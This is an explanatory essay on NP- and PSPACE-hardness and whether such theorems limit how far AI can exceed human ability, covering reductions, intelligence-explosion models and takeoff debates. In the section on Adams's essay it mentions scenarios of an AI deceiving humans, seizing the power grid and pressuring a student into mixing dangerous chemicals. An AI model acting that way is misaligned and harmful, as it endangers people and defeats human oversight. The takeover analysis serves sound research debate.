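# What NP-hardness and PSPACE-hardness do and do not imply about the limits of intelligence

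## What it means for a problem to be NP-hard or PSPACE-hard

Computational complexity theory studies how much time and memory a problem requires as its inputs grow. Theorists have proved that certain problems are NP-hard or PSPACE-hard. Roughly, this means that a method that solved every case of such a problem quickly would also solve thousands of other problems for which no one has found a fast method. Most theorists think no such method exists. Planning a delivery route, checking whether a set of rules is consistent and finding the best move in a board game can all lead to problems of this sort. A hardness theorem is a good deal narrower than the word "hard" suggests. This matters for judging the hardness argument, in which some writers conclude from these theorems that no machine, however intelligent, could be much more capable than people at such tasks.

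### Problems, instances and running time

A decision problem is a general question whose answer on each input is yes or no. Each input is an instance. "Is there a way to make this logical formula true?" is a decision problem, and any one formula is an instance of it. Its usual name is SAT, short for satisfiability. Here is a small instance with three variables, x, y and z, each of which is either true or false:

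> (x or y or z) and (not x or not y or z) and (x or not y or not z) and (not x or y or not z)

The four brackets are clauses, and the formula is true when every clause is true. Each clause has three parts, so this is also an instance of 3-SAT, the version of the problem that allows only such clauses. Three variables have eight possible assignments of true and false, and each clause rules out exactly one. The first clause fails only when all three variables are false, and the second only when x and y are true and z is false. The four assignments left are those in which an odd number of variables are true. One of them sets x true and the other two false, so the answer is yes. Adding the other four three-part clauses that can be built from x, y and z would rule out these four assignments too, and the answer would be no.

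Trying all eight assignments by hand takes about a minute. Each additional variable doubles the number of assignments, so exhaustive search, which tries every candidate in turn, has 2ⁿ assignments to try when there are n variables.

| Variables (n) | Assignments (2ⁿ) | Time at a billion checks per second | n³, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | about a millionth of a second | 1,000 |
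| 50 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | about 13 days | 125,000 |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | about 40 trillion years | 1,000,000 |

The size of an instance is written n. For a formula, n is usually the number of variables, and for a map, the number of cities. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a constant times some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) contrasts multiplication with factoring. The method taught in school multiplies two n-digit numbers in about n² steps, while the fastest known method for splitting an n-digit number into its prime factors takes roughly 2^(n^(1/3)) steps, which grows faster than any polynomial.

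Theorists use polynomial time as the cutoff for efficient algorithms partly for convenience. Which problems meet the cutoff doesn't depend on the details of the machine or how the input is written down, and a polynomial-time algorithm that calls another as a subroutine still runs in polynomial time. As Aaronson points out, the cutoff has also matched the difference between fast and slow in practice often enough for theorists to become comfortable with it.

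Many real tasks involve finding the best option rather than answering a yes-or-no question. In the traveling salesman problem, for instance, the goal is to find the shortest tour through a list of cities. Theorists turn this into a decision problem by adding a threshold and asking whether there is a tour shorter than, say, 900 kilometers. Repeating the question with different thresholds soon finds the shortest length, so a fast method for the decision problem would also give a fast way to find that length.

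### P and NP

P is the class of decision problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of decision problems whose yes-answers an algorithm can check in polynomial time, given the right evidence. SAT is in NP because a satisfying assignment is such evidence, which an algorithm can check by substituting the values into the formula. No one knows of similarly short evidence that would show, in general, that a formula has no satisfying assignment. As Aaronson points out, NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial", not "non-polynomial".

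Every problem in P is also in NP, because an algorithm that can find the answer quickly doesn't need evidence. The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P. If P = NP, a computer could quickly find a solution to any problem whose solutions people can quickly recognize.

Kurt Gödel raised a form of this question in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, asking how long a machine must take to decide whether a mathematical statement has a proof of at most n symbols. A computer could try all the roughly 2ⁿ candidate texts, but at n = 1,000 this would take longer than the stars will burn. Gödel saw no obvious reason why a far faster method should be impossible. He wrote that if a method needed only about n or n² steps, machines could replace the mathematician's mental effort on yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms.

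### Reductions, hardness and completeness

In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow imagines an employee at Meta whose boss wants a clique of 300 Facebook users, meaning 300 people who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a significantly faster way to find one than trying every group of 300. This is the same difficulty as in SAT, though the two problems look different. We can see this through a reduction, which is an efficient translation of one problem into another, so that solving the second also solves the first.

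We can turn the formula above into a clique problem. We invent one person for each part of each clause, which makes twelve people, and make two of them friends if they come from different clauses and do not contradict each other, as "x" and "not x" would. Any clique of four has one member from each clause, and no two of them conflict, so together they describe an assignment that makes every clause true. The assignment with x true and the others false yields such a clique: "x" from the first clause, "not y" from the second, "x" from the third, and "not z" from the fourth. If the formula had no satisfying assignment, there would be no clique of four. The same method works for a formula of any size and is quick to carry out.

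So a fast method for cliques would give a fast method for 3-SAT. This means that if 3-SAT has no fast method, neither does the clique problem. People often get the direction of the translation backwards. To show that a new problem is hard, one translates a problem already believed hard into the new one. Translating the new problem into SAT shows only that it is no harder than SAT, which is true of many easy problems.

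In the early 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently showed that every problem in NP reduces to satisfiability (SAT). The idea is to write out the work of the evidence-checking algorithm as a formula, with variables for the contents of each memory cell at each moment and clauses for the rules that take the machine from one moment to the next. The formula has a satisfying assignment exactly when some evidence would make the checker answer yes. A problem to which every problem in NP reduces is NP-hard, and if it also belongs to NP, it is NP-complete. SAT, 3-SAT, clique and the threshold version of the traveling salesman problem are all NP-complete, along with tens of thousands of others, by Fortnow's count. A polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would yield polynomial-time algorithms for all the others.

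A reduction guarantees only that a polynomial running time stays polynomial. It may turn an instance of size n into one of size n² or n³, which changes the actual running time enormously. OpenAI's proof in October 2026 refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a conjecture about how slow 3-SAT must be, but the new algorithm did not give a faster one for the traveling salesman problem. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that translating the problem into 3-SAT adds so many variables that it cancels the gain.

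### Alternating moves and PSPACE

We can turn the same formula into a game between Ann, who wants it to come out true, and Ben, who wants it false. Ann sets x, then Ben sets y, then Ann sets z. Ann can force a win if there is a value of x such that for every value of y there is a value of z that makes the formula true. She can, because the formula is true exactly when an odd number of variables are true, and she moves last, so she can always make the number odd. If Ben instead sets x and z and Ann sets only y, Ben moves last and can always make the number even, so Ann loses. The formula is satisfiable in both games, but in the second Ann no longer controls all the choices that matter.

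Questions of the form "is there a move such that for every reply there is a move..." seem harder than SAT because a yes-answer doesn't come with short evidence. One satisfying assignment is enough in SAT, but in the game Ann would have to show a strategy that answers everything Ben might do. If there are 100 variables and Ben sets half of them, that strategy has to cover 2⁵⁰ lines of play.

A computer can solve the game with limited memory by working through the lines of play one at a time. It stores only the current line and a note of what it has already tried at each turn, then reuses the space. This places the game in PSPACE, the class of decision problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A problem is PSPACE-hard if every problem in PSPACE reduces to it, and PSPACE-complete if it is also in PSPACE. The formula game, with no fixed limit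 on the number of variables, is PSPACE-complete. Many two-player board games have the same alternating structure.

Every PSPACE-hard problem is also NP-hard. A computer can search exhaustively for evidence using little memory, by writing down one candidate, checking it, erasing it and going on to the next, so every problem in NP is also in PSPACE. If every problem in PSPACE reduces to a given problem, then every problem in NP does too. SAT is the special case of the game in which Ann sets every variable.

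EXPTIME contains the decision problems that some algorithm solves in exponential time, meaning at most 2 to the power of some polynomial in n. It includes all of PSPACE, because a machine with m bits of memory has only about 2ᵐ distinct states and loops forever if it returns to an earlier one. A machine that finishes must therefore do so within about 2ᵐ steps, which is exponential time when m is polynomial in n. In the sequence P, NP, PSPACE, EXPTIME, each class contains the one before it.

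### The exact form of a hardness theorem

With these definitions, the statement "this problem is NP-hard" has the following consequence:

> If P ≠ NP, then no algorithm solves every instance of the problem correctly in polynomial time.

If P ≠ NP, then for every algorithm for an NP-hard problem and every polynomial p, there is an instance of some size n on which the algorithm either gives a wrong answer or takes more than p(n) steps.

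Nobody has proved the condition P ≠ NP. For a PSPACE-hard problem, the corresponding condition is P ≠ PSPACE. This assumption is weaker and therefore safer, because it follows from P ≠ NP but could hold even if P = NP.

The phrase *no algorithm* makes the claim strong because it includes methods that nobody has thought of yet. It also includes trained neural networks, which are algorithms too. Strictly, the phrase refers to deterministic procedures on ordinary computers. Ruling out randomized or quantum methods requires somewhat stronger assumptions, which most theorists also accept.

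The theorem concerns the worst case, because the standard requires an algorithm to handle *every instance*. An algorithm that fails only on rare, peculiar inputs still misses the standard. There must be infinitely many failures, because one could patch a finite number by storing the right answers in a table. The theorem does not establish how common these failures are among instances of a given size.

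*Correctly* means the exact answer. For an optimization problem, a tour one percent longer than the shortest counts as a failure.

*In polynomial time* describes growth as n increases without limit. Nothing follows about n = 100, or about any other single size.

Finally, *the problem* is the mathematical object, defined by a set of instances and a question about them. The theorem does not establish whether that object is a good model of what a dispatcher or a chess player does in practice.

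Some problems are provably outside P, without any unproven assumption. Among them are the EXPTIME-complete problems, which are in EXPTIME and to which everything in EXPTIME reduces. Aaronson mentions that there are problems known to need more than polynomial time, though none of them is known to be in NP. To prove that P ≠ EXPTIME, we can define a program D that takes the text of any program M, of length n, and runs M on that text for at most 2ⁿ steps. D then gives the opposite of M's answer, or "no" if M has not finished. D takes exponential time. Suppose some polynomial-time program Q always gave the same answers as D. We can pad the text of Q with idle instructions until 2ⁿ exceeds Q's running time. Given the padded text, D runs Q to the end and gives the opposite answer, which contradicts the assumption that they always agree. Hence P ≠ EXPTIME, and no EXPTIME-complete problem can be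 in P. One such problem is deciding whether a given program halts within t steps, where t is written in ordinary digits, so that a 20-digit t can allow more than 10¹⁹ steps.

It also follows that at least one of the inclusions P ⊆ NP ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXPTIME is strict, but no one has proved which. The EXPTIME theorems do not rely on an unproved conjecture, but they still concern algorithms that solve every instance exactly, and how their running time grows as inputs get arbitrarily large.

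### Hard problems and slow algorithms

A hardness theorem is about a problem, and therefore about every algorithm that solves it. The slowness of one algorithm is no evidence that the problem is hard. Exhaustive search is slow on SAT, but trying every possible order is also a slow way to sort a list, even though other algorithms sort quickly.

Linear programming is the classic warning. The task is to get the best value of some quantity, such as profit, within limits on labor, materials and so on, when all the relations are linear. Geometrically, the permitted choices form a many-sided solid with one dimension for each quantity to be chosen, and if a best choice exists, one can normally find it at a corner. The simplex method, which George Dantzig devised in the 1940s, moves along the edges from corner to corner, improving the value as it goes. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty built distorted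 d-dimensional cubes on which the method, using Dantzig's rule for choosing the next edge, visits all 2ᵈ corners.

The optimization researcher Sophie Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that no rule can make a simplex method run in polynomial time on every instance if the method keeps strictly to corners and edges. On some solids, even the shortest route along the edges between two corners is too long. This follows from a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture that OpenAI released on 24 November 2026. The conjecture held that any two corners are connected by a route along the edges of at most polynomial length.

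Yet linear programming is in P. Leonid Khachiyan proved this in 1979 with the ellipsoid method, which ignores the edges and closes in on the solution with a sequence of shrinking ellipsoids. Gil Kalai's *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (2026) lists the disproof of the Hirsch conjecture alongside a new "strongly polynomial" algorithm for linear programming, whose number of arithmetic operations does not grow with the number of digits in the data. So the same week brought proof that the textbook simplex method is irreparably slow in the worst case and that the problem it solves is easier than anyone had proved before. Huiberts notes that the versions people run in practice shift the limits by tiny amounts, and that simplex methods with such shifts do run in polynomial time. She also passes on an AI system's estimate that the smallest of the new bad solids has 10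 to the power 10¹⁹ dimensions.

### P versus NP in early December 2026

P versus NP was still open in early December 2026, although AI systems had by then settled many related questions. The closest result came on 23 November, when Anthropic released a proof by its system that VP ≠ VNP and OpenAI released another later the same day. Leslie Valiant introduced VP and VNP in the late 1970s as algebraic counterparts of P and NP, hoping they would be easier to prove different.

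The determinant and the permanent are both functions of a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For an n-by-n table, both functions add up one product for every way of picking one entry from each row and column, but the determinant gives half of these products a minus sign. The minus signs make shortcuts possible, so a computer can find the determinant in polynomial time. Computing the permanent is as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a formula. The determinant is in VP, which consists, roughly, of the polynomials that one can compute with a polynomial number of additions and multiplications. The permanent is in VNP, and the new proofs show that it is not in VP.

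Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic's proof gives a lower bound of 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations, for some constant c > 0, and that OpenAI's gives the same bound with 5/4 instead of 4/3. Since n^k = 2^(k log n) for any fixed k, both bounds eventually exceed every polynomial. Both are far below the roughly 2ⁿ operations that the best known method takes.

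This does not settle P versus NP, because computing with only additions and multiplications may be much less powerful than general computation. Fortnow gives an example in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula is ever true, is NP-complete. The algebraic version, which asks whether a calculation made of additions and multiplications ever yields anything but zero, is easy to solve by trying random numbers. Methods that work for algebraic problems therefore need not carry over to general computation.

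Theorists disagree about how far off a proof is. On 25 November, Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote of feeling for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". Aaronson was reacting to another result from OpenAI, which established exactly how fast the number of steps needed to multiply large tables of numbers must grow. Proving this requires showing that every possible method takes at least a certain number of steps. That is the same type of claim as P ≠ NP, and Aaronson had never expected it to be much easier to prove. Fortnow, writing on Computational Complexity on 3 December, expects no proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". A proof would have to rule out every efficient algorithm, including every possible setting of a neural network's weights, and Fortnow sees no good way to do that. A reader replied under the post that AI may soon do centuries'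 worth of mathematics in months, so Fortnow is in effect betting that centuries' worth of work will not produce a proof.

The reply has some force, given how forecasts in this area have fared. A month earlier, in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow admitted that in 2022 he had failed to imagine AI finding proofs within five years. Fortnow and Aaronson both believe, though, that P ≠ NP. Aaronson put the probability at 97 percent before the refutation of the ETH, 95 percent after it, and 96 percent after the VP ≠ VNP proofs.

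VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported on 6 December that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the US National Security Agency of unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break codes, though they had not broken encryption. Even breaking a code would not settle whether P = NP. Factoring, on which much encryption relies, is in NP, but nobody has shown that it is NP-hard, so a fast factoring method could exist even if P ≠ NP.

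We could not directly infer what machines can do from a proof that P = NP or that P ≠ NP. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, point out that a proof of P = NP need not supply a method fast enough to use. Fortnow makes the same point on Computational Complexity and adds that P ≠ NP could be true while SAT solvers and neural networks work well on the problems people care about.

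## The argument from hardness to limits on intelligence

Since a hardness theorem alone tells us little about what machines can do, the hardness argument needs further premises. Its defenders seldom list them. Written out, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. The tasks that would give an agent power, such as planning, inventing things and outwitting rivals, are NP-hard or worse.
2. No efficient algorithm exists for these tasks.
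3. So the instances that matter are out of reach.
4. An agent can succeed at the tasks only by solving those instances.
5. So more intelligence or more computing power buys little.

Premise 2 follows from premise 1 if P ≠ NP. Premises 3 and 5 do not follow from the earlier lines without further assumptions. For instance, "out of reach" could mean for people today or for any agent that could ever exist. If it means people today, a better agent might still solve the instances, and premise 5 holds only if improvement takes very large resources. If it means any possible agent, premise 5 follows immediately, but no hardness theorem comes close to establishing premise 3.

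### What the argument's defenders claim

Some defenders of the argument apply it to the difficulty of building a very intelligent machine, and others to what such a machine could do once built. Phil Goetz made the second kind of argument in August 2005 on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. Goetz wrote that people fear an unfriendly AI because they expect it to outthink them. To think more intelligently, Goetz argued, one must add a layer of abstraction or more knowledge, and either way the computation required grows exponentially with the number of things one reasons about. Goetz concluded that an AI with a tenth to a hundredth of a human's computing power could not outthink a human, or could do so only very slowly.

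The exponential growth weakens this safeguard. If each additional item doubles the computation required, a hundredfold cut in computing power reduces the number of items an AI can handle by fewer than seven, since 2⁷ = 128. Somewhat better reasoning methods could make up the difference.

Another participant objected that an AI might optimize itself to work within any limit. Mikko Särelä (2005), in *Re: Complexity tells us to maybe not fear UFAI*, answered that this assumes the AI's problems have tractable solutions, whereas many interesting problems are NP-hard. Särelä allowed that the AI might discover that P = NP, or that the problems might have good approximation algorithms, in which case taking away computing power would not hold it back much. Allowing for approximation weakens the argument considerably, because many NP-hard problems have good approximations.

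Särelä also argued that when an AI designs its own chips, progress speeds up only if the chips' power grows faster than the work needed to design them. Each generation of chips has taken more computer time and far more human effort to design than the one before, so faster chips would not necessarily let the AI design the next generation in half the time, as people often expect. If power and design work grow at the same rate, Särelä expected ordinary exponential growth.

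Ramez Naam, a science-fiction writer, developed this line of thought in two guest posts on the novelist Charlie Stross's blog. He argued against a "hard takeoff", in which an AI designs a smarter AI, which designs a smarter one still, in less and less time. An updated version of the first post, *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, objects that the difficulty of most real problems grows faster than their size. For example, chemists have trillions of times more computing power per dollar than they had in the 1950s, but simulating molecules is still hard. Naam also points to Intel, where tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores design better processors, yet the doubling time has stayed roughly constant and there has been no takeoff. William Hertling's *the singularity is still closer than it appears* (2014) soon replied to the guest posts that the question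 resembles the Drake equation for extraterrestrial life, a string of probabilities that nobody knows precisely.

Naam believes that people can build minds in software, calls the arrival of digital minds with human-level or greater reasoning "a big deal", and does not conclude that machines can't be much more capable than people. The worked example in the first post supposes that designing intelligence is an n² problem, which complexity theorists would call efficiently solvable, so that post does not rely on NP-hardness. In the follow-up post, which the essayist Gwern Branwen quotes at length in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Naam observes that finding an exact solution to the traveling salesman problem takes exponential time, and thinks that raising intelligence may well do so too. This is an analogy, and Naam offers no reduction from the traveling salesman problem, or from any other hard problem,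 to the design of an AI.

A more mathematical version treats AI design as a search through all possible programs for one that scores high on some measure of intelligence. Its proponents conjecture that the search time grows exponentially with the length of the program. Other writers claim to have proved something similar about learning from data. One objection is that evolution had limited resources and still produced human brains. Proponents reply that evolution may have been extremely lucky, since people could ask the question only on a planet where it had succeeded. That reply does not easily explain octopuses, crows and dolphins, whose considerable intelligence evolved separately from ours and was not needed for people to exist and ask the question. Even if the conjecture is true, it concerns the difficulty of finding a design and puts no limit on what the program could do once someone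 found it or copied it from the brain.

In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, Keith Adams (2026) comes closest to making the full hardness argument. Adams complains that nobody can prove theorems about the limits of intelligence because "intelligence", unlike "hardness", has no technical definition. Adams's examples are the traveling salesman problem, SAT, and packing the most valuable set of items into a bag with a weight limit, all of which lead to NP-complete problems. Hardness theorems apply to an AI however intelligent it is, and Adams expects hard problems to come up often enough in ordinary settings to box in any AI, "just as we find ourselves". Adams also wants engineers to build such boxes deliberately out of hard problems, as cryptographers do.

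Adams is mainly concerned with policy, and thinks people who want to ban research or nationalize an industry should be backed by a theory at least as rigorous as complexity theory. But the essay does not connect hard problems with the abilities that worry those people. It mentions deceiving humans, seizing the power grid and pressuring a student into mixing dangerous chemicals, without naming an NP-hard problem that an AI would have to solve to do any of these. Premise 1 is therefore an assumption in Adams's essay. Adams most directly defends the claim that no machine can be godlike, which leaves open whether one could be far more capable than people.

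Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, writes in a passage that Gwern quotes that some mathematical problems will always be challenging or impossible for computers, so people who push forward the boundary of hard problems need never lack work. He also mentions that computers play chess and Go at superhuman levels. Gwern points out that this undermines the argument, because those games are computationally hard in the relevant way.

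Mathematics is no longer a safe example either, because AI systems now find important proofs even though Gödel's question about short proofs is an NP-complete problem. Anthropic's *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a second refutation of the ETH, separate from OpenAI's. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, writing 14 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The model had to find only one proof, which does not require a fast method for finding every short proof.

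### What more computing power buys

The best support for premise 5 is arithmetic. Suppose a search takes aⁿ steps on an instance with n variables. With k times as much computing power, an agent can handle log k / log a more variables, however many it could handle before. If the search takes nᶜ steps instead, the same increase multiplies the number of variables it can handle by k^(1/c). The table shows the effect of a thousandfold increase, starting from 10¹⁸ steps, which take about 32 years at a billion steps per second.

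| Cost of an instance of size n | Largest n with 10¹⁸ steps | Largest n with 10²¹ steps | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2ⁿ | about 60 | about 70 | about 10 more |
| 1.3ⁿ | about 158 | about 184 | about 26 more |
| n³ | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 10 times as many |

In both exponential rows, the manageable size grows by only a sixth. Doubling it would require squaring the budget, from 10¹⁸ steps to 10³⁶. An agent that searches this way and depends on solving larger instances will therefore gain little from better hardware, and the hardness argument is right to that extent.

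The table also shows how much the benefit of more computing power depends on how quickly a method's running time grows with n. The trillionfold growth in computing power per dollar that Naam mentions in chemistry adds only 40 variables to a 2ⁿ search, but it makes the manageable size a million times larger for a method that takes n² time, such as the fastest approximate methods in Naam's example. If those methods still give poor answers, as Naam says, they are limited by their accuracy rather than by n² growth.

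On the same hardware, switching from the 2ⁿ method to the 1.3ⁿ method in the table lets an agent handle about 98 more variables. With the 2ⁿ method, the same gain would require about 3 × 10²⁹ times as much computing power. So premise 5 conflates computing power with intelligence, though their returns can be very different. More computing power adds few variables to what an exponential search can handle, but a more intelligent agent might find a better method, as theorists did when they reduced the guaranteed running time for 3-SAT from 2ⁿ to about 1.3ⁿ. Hardness theorems limit how good a method can be, but they still allow large improvements among methods that take more than polynomial time.

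The refutation of the ETH shows that faster algorithms are possible than most theorists thought. For every constant c above zero, an algorithm that takes 2^(o(n)) steps eventually needs fewer steps than one that takes 2^(cn). In the long run, each further thousandfold increase in computing power therefore adds more variables to the largest solvable instance than the last increase did.

For now, the calculations in the table still hold for any formula that someone might want to solve. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider worked out from the parameters of OpenAI's algorithm that its fastest version tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is too many for any computer to store.

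### Naam's model of self-improvement

Naam gives the example of an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it. We can reconstruct the calculation by assuming that designing a mind of intelligence I takes I² units of work, that a designer of intelligence I does I units of work per year, and that every designer has four years. A team with an intelligence of 1 does four units of work and builds an AI with an intelligence of 2. That AI does eight units and builds a successor with an intelligence of √8, or about 2.8, which is Naam's gain of 40 percent. The successor builds an AI with an intelligence of about 3.4, a gain of 19 percent, and that AI builds one of about 3.7. The sequence approaches but never exceeds 4, twice the first AI's intelligence, because a machine at that level has just enough time to design its equal.

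In his original post, Naam said that the new AI would be only 70 percent as intelligent as its designer, apparently because he divided by √2 instead of multiplying. Gwern objected that an AI could always do better than that by copying itself. This objection doesn't apply to the corrected figures, but the ceiling still comes from how the model is set up.

One reason is that every designer gets the same four years on the same hardware. With eight years the ceiling would be 8 instead of 4, and if each generation had more computers than the last, without limit, there would be no ceiling. Gwern makes this point against Naam, arguing that a capable agent can acquire more resources, as humanity has done and as companies with millions of processor cores do, and that nobody has yet reached the limit of how much computation is possible on Earth. This is a good reply to a model where the work required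 is I², but a weaker one where the work is truly exponential, because a millionfold increase in resources adds only about 20 to the largest n that a 2ⁿ search can handle.

The ceiling also depends on each designer starting from scratch. Suppose instead that each designer improves the existing design and does only the additional work. An AI with an intelligence of 2 embodies four units of work and adds eight more, so its successor has an intelligence of √12. The sequence is then 2, 3.5, 5.1, 6.8 and so on, with steps that approach 2. Each doubling takes longer than the last, so this is not a takeoff, but intelligence still grows without bound.

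*the ai explosion might never happen*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the same divide in terms of returns to research on AI software. Above a certain threshold, software doubles in quality faster and faster, even on fixed hardware. Below it, the doublings slow down and progress stalls. In Naam's units, if designers can build on earlier work and the total effort needed to reach intelligence I is Iᶜ, the threshold is c = 1. Naam assumed c = 2. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* models cases on both sides, including some where self-improvement only makes progress several times faster. Hardness theorems don't determine c, which has to be estimated from data on how research effort turns into better systems.

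A ceiling on intelligence might not matter much. Gwern points out that I. J. Good and Vernor Vinge, who introduced and popularized the idea of an intelligence explosion, did not require it to go on forever. They thought it was important because it would end somewhere above human intelligence. Naam's model also ends above human intelligence, with an AI four times as intelligent as the team that built the first one.

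### Small advantages and large outcomes

Premise 5 also requires that a slightly better solver gets only slightly better results. Gwern reconstructs the hardness argument in eight steps and lists the parts of this assumption as separate steps: solving a slightly larger problem brings a slightly larger reward, and slightly larger rewards have small consequences in the long run. Complexity theory doesn't address either claim, because it doesn't cover what a solution is worth.

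Gwern gives several cases in which they fail. A runner who wins by a fraction of a second takes the whole prize. A shipping company may have costs equal to 97 percent of its revenue, in which case cutting them by one percent raises its profit by about a third. An investor whose money grows one percent faster each year has about 64 percent more after fifty years, which is a fortune on a large fund but not enough to dominate the world.

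Small advantages can also build up within a single project. Suppose a plan has 500 steps and fails if any of them goes wrong. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes the plan less than one time in a hundred. At 99.9 percent per step, the chance is about 61 percent, though the two agents would be hard to tell apart on any single step.

Gwern's chess example is similar. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was about 2882, and the leading program in 2016, Komodo, was rated about 3358. The standard rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 0.94 per game. If we treat this as the chance of winning each game, Komodo wins 99.8 percent of five-game matches. The calculation is rough, because an expected score counts a draw as half a win and strong players draw often. Neither player is close to solving chess, but Komodo's advantage is still enough to win almost every match.

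Some rewards grow in proportion to performance. A driver whose route is one percent shorter saves about one percent of the fuel, and if every powerful ability worked like that, premise 5 would be more plausible. The defender needs to show that the important tasks are more like saving fuel than winning a race. Competition for money, territory or political power often looks more like a race, because the result depends on who does better, not just on how well each side does.

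The number of minds matters too. Gwern considers a machine that runs a copy of a human mind and solves no harder problems than a human can. People could copy it onto as much hardware as they had, and millions of such minds could change the economy and scientific research even if none of them were better than a person at an NP-hard problem.

### Applying the argument to people

Nothing in the five premises is specific to machines. Gwern illustrates this with a parable about two roundworms, each with 302 neurons, who debate whether a far more intelligent creature is possible. The skeptic argues that finding the best way through a maze is exponentially difficult, so a worm with 1,000 neurons would do hardly any better than one with 302 while using more than three times the resources. At the end, a developer buys the farm and builders pave over the worms' compost heap. The skeptic may be right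 about mazes, but we can't infer from this how far other creatures might exceed worms.

The same theorems apply to human brains, at least if a computer could in principle simulate one. Naam accepts that minds can run on other hardware, and Adams says that hard problems limit people too. In a passage that Gwern quotes, Aaronson remarks that P ≠ NP would limit all digital computation and plausibly brains as well, so it can't be used to show how they differ. To defeat humanity, robots would only need rules of thumb that were less imperfect than ours, not a fast way to solve every NP problem.

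The theorems therefore limit every agent but don't show how close people are to that limit. To argue that humans are close, one would need facts about them, such as how large an instance they can handle and how good their methods are. People do badly at plain exhaustive search. It takes exponential time for both people and computers, but in the minute that a person needs for a three-variable formula, a computer that makes a billion checks per second can try every assignment of a 35-variable one.

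A defender can accept all this and give up the claim that people are near the ceiling. A better argument is that when search time grows exponentially, even large differences in computing power have little effect on what agents can solve. If a search over n variables takes 2ⁿ steps, an agent with a thousand times the computing power of another can handle only about ten more variables in the same time, and going from 60 to 70 would bring little benefit. On this view, people may be far below the ceiling, but an agent closer to it would have little advantage over them.

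This answer is coherent, but it needs evidence that hardness theorems don't provide. The defender would have to measure how performance on important tasks changes as agents get more computing power, and find that it levels off around the human level. If it levels off only far above that, a machine could still become much more capable than people. The measurements would also have to let each agent use its own best method, since the table shows that a better method can help more than any realistic amount of hardware. Then the defender would have to show that the rewards level off along with performance. For AI that improves AI, the quantity to measure is what Eliezer Yudkowsky calls "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much additional thinking an agent gets by using its thinking to improve its hardware or algorithms.

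The limited evidence is mixed. Gwern compares species by their number of neurons. A mouse has 71 million, or 284 times as many as a fly, but does not seem 284 times as intelligent. A human has 86 billion, about 113 times as many as a cat. Gwern takes this to show diminishing returns, as the defender predicts. But the consequences did not diminish, since humans, unlike cats, have transformed the planet. People also score within a narrow range on some simple tests, though their incomes and scientific achievements differ enormously. Most can repeat between three and seven digits backwards, for example. Neither comparison is decisive, because we have no agreed unit for measuring how much more intelligent a human is than a cat, and incomes depend on much besides intelligence. Still, both suggest that small differences in capacity can go with large differences in outcome, which cannot be true if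 the compression answer is right.

Premise 2 follows from complexity theory if one grants premise 1 and P ≠ NP. The other premises do not, but four common errors make them seem to. The first is to treat a formal decision problem as the task an agent faces, which supports premise 1 because the theorem then seems to be about the task itself. The second is to read worst-case results as typical-case results, which supports premise 3 because the instances that matter then appear to be among the hard ones. The third is to read asymptotic results as limits at fixed sizes. This also supports premise 3, because any instance of practical size then looks too large, and it supports premise 5 when someone infers the return on more computing power from the growth rate alone. The fourth is to count only exact optimality as success, which supports premise 4.

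## Worst cases and typical cases

A hardness theorem does not establish premise 3 of the hardness argument, that the instances that matter are too hard to solve. The instances on which an efficient algorithm fails could be too rare for anyone to encounter, or too peculiar to arise in any real task.

An NP-complete problem can be easy on almost all inputs. In one such problem, the input is a string of n binary digits, and the answer is yes exactly when the first half is all zeros and the second half encodes a satisfiable logical formula. The problem is NP-complete because we can translate any SAT instance into it by putting an equal number of zeros in front. But a random 100-digit input starts with 50 zeros only about once in 10¹⁵ tries, so a program that always answers "no" is right almost every time, though it is useless for SAT.

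Natural problems can differ in the same way. *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (Impagliazzo, 1995) points out that two problems can both be NP-complete even though only one can be solved quickly on most instances that arise in practice.

### Defining "hard on average"

Average-case complexity is the study of how algorithms perform on instances drawn from a stated probability distribution. Leonid Levin laid its foundations in the 1980s, and even defining "efficient on average" took some care.

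The obvious definition of efficiency on typical inputs, a low average running time, is flawed because a change of machine can make an easy problem count as hard, as Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008) explain in *Average-Case Complexity*. Suppose an algorithm takes n² steps on every input of length n except one, where it takes 2ⁿ. There are 2ⁿ inputs, so the average is only about n² + 1. On a different type of computer that needs the square of the original number of steps, the bad input takes 2²ⁿ steps, which raises the average above 2ⁿ. The median running time avoids this problem, but by that measure an algorithm could count as efficient even if it took exponential time on 30 percent of inputs.

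Levin's solution was to require that slow runs be rare in proportion to how slow they are. In an equivalent form, an algorithm is efficient on average if there are a polynomial p and a constant c > 0 such that, for every n and every T,

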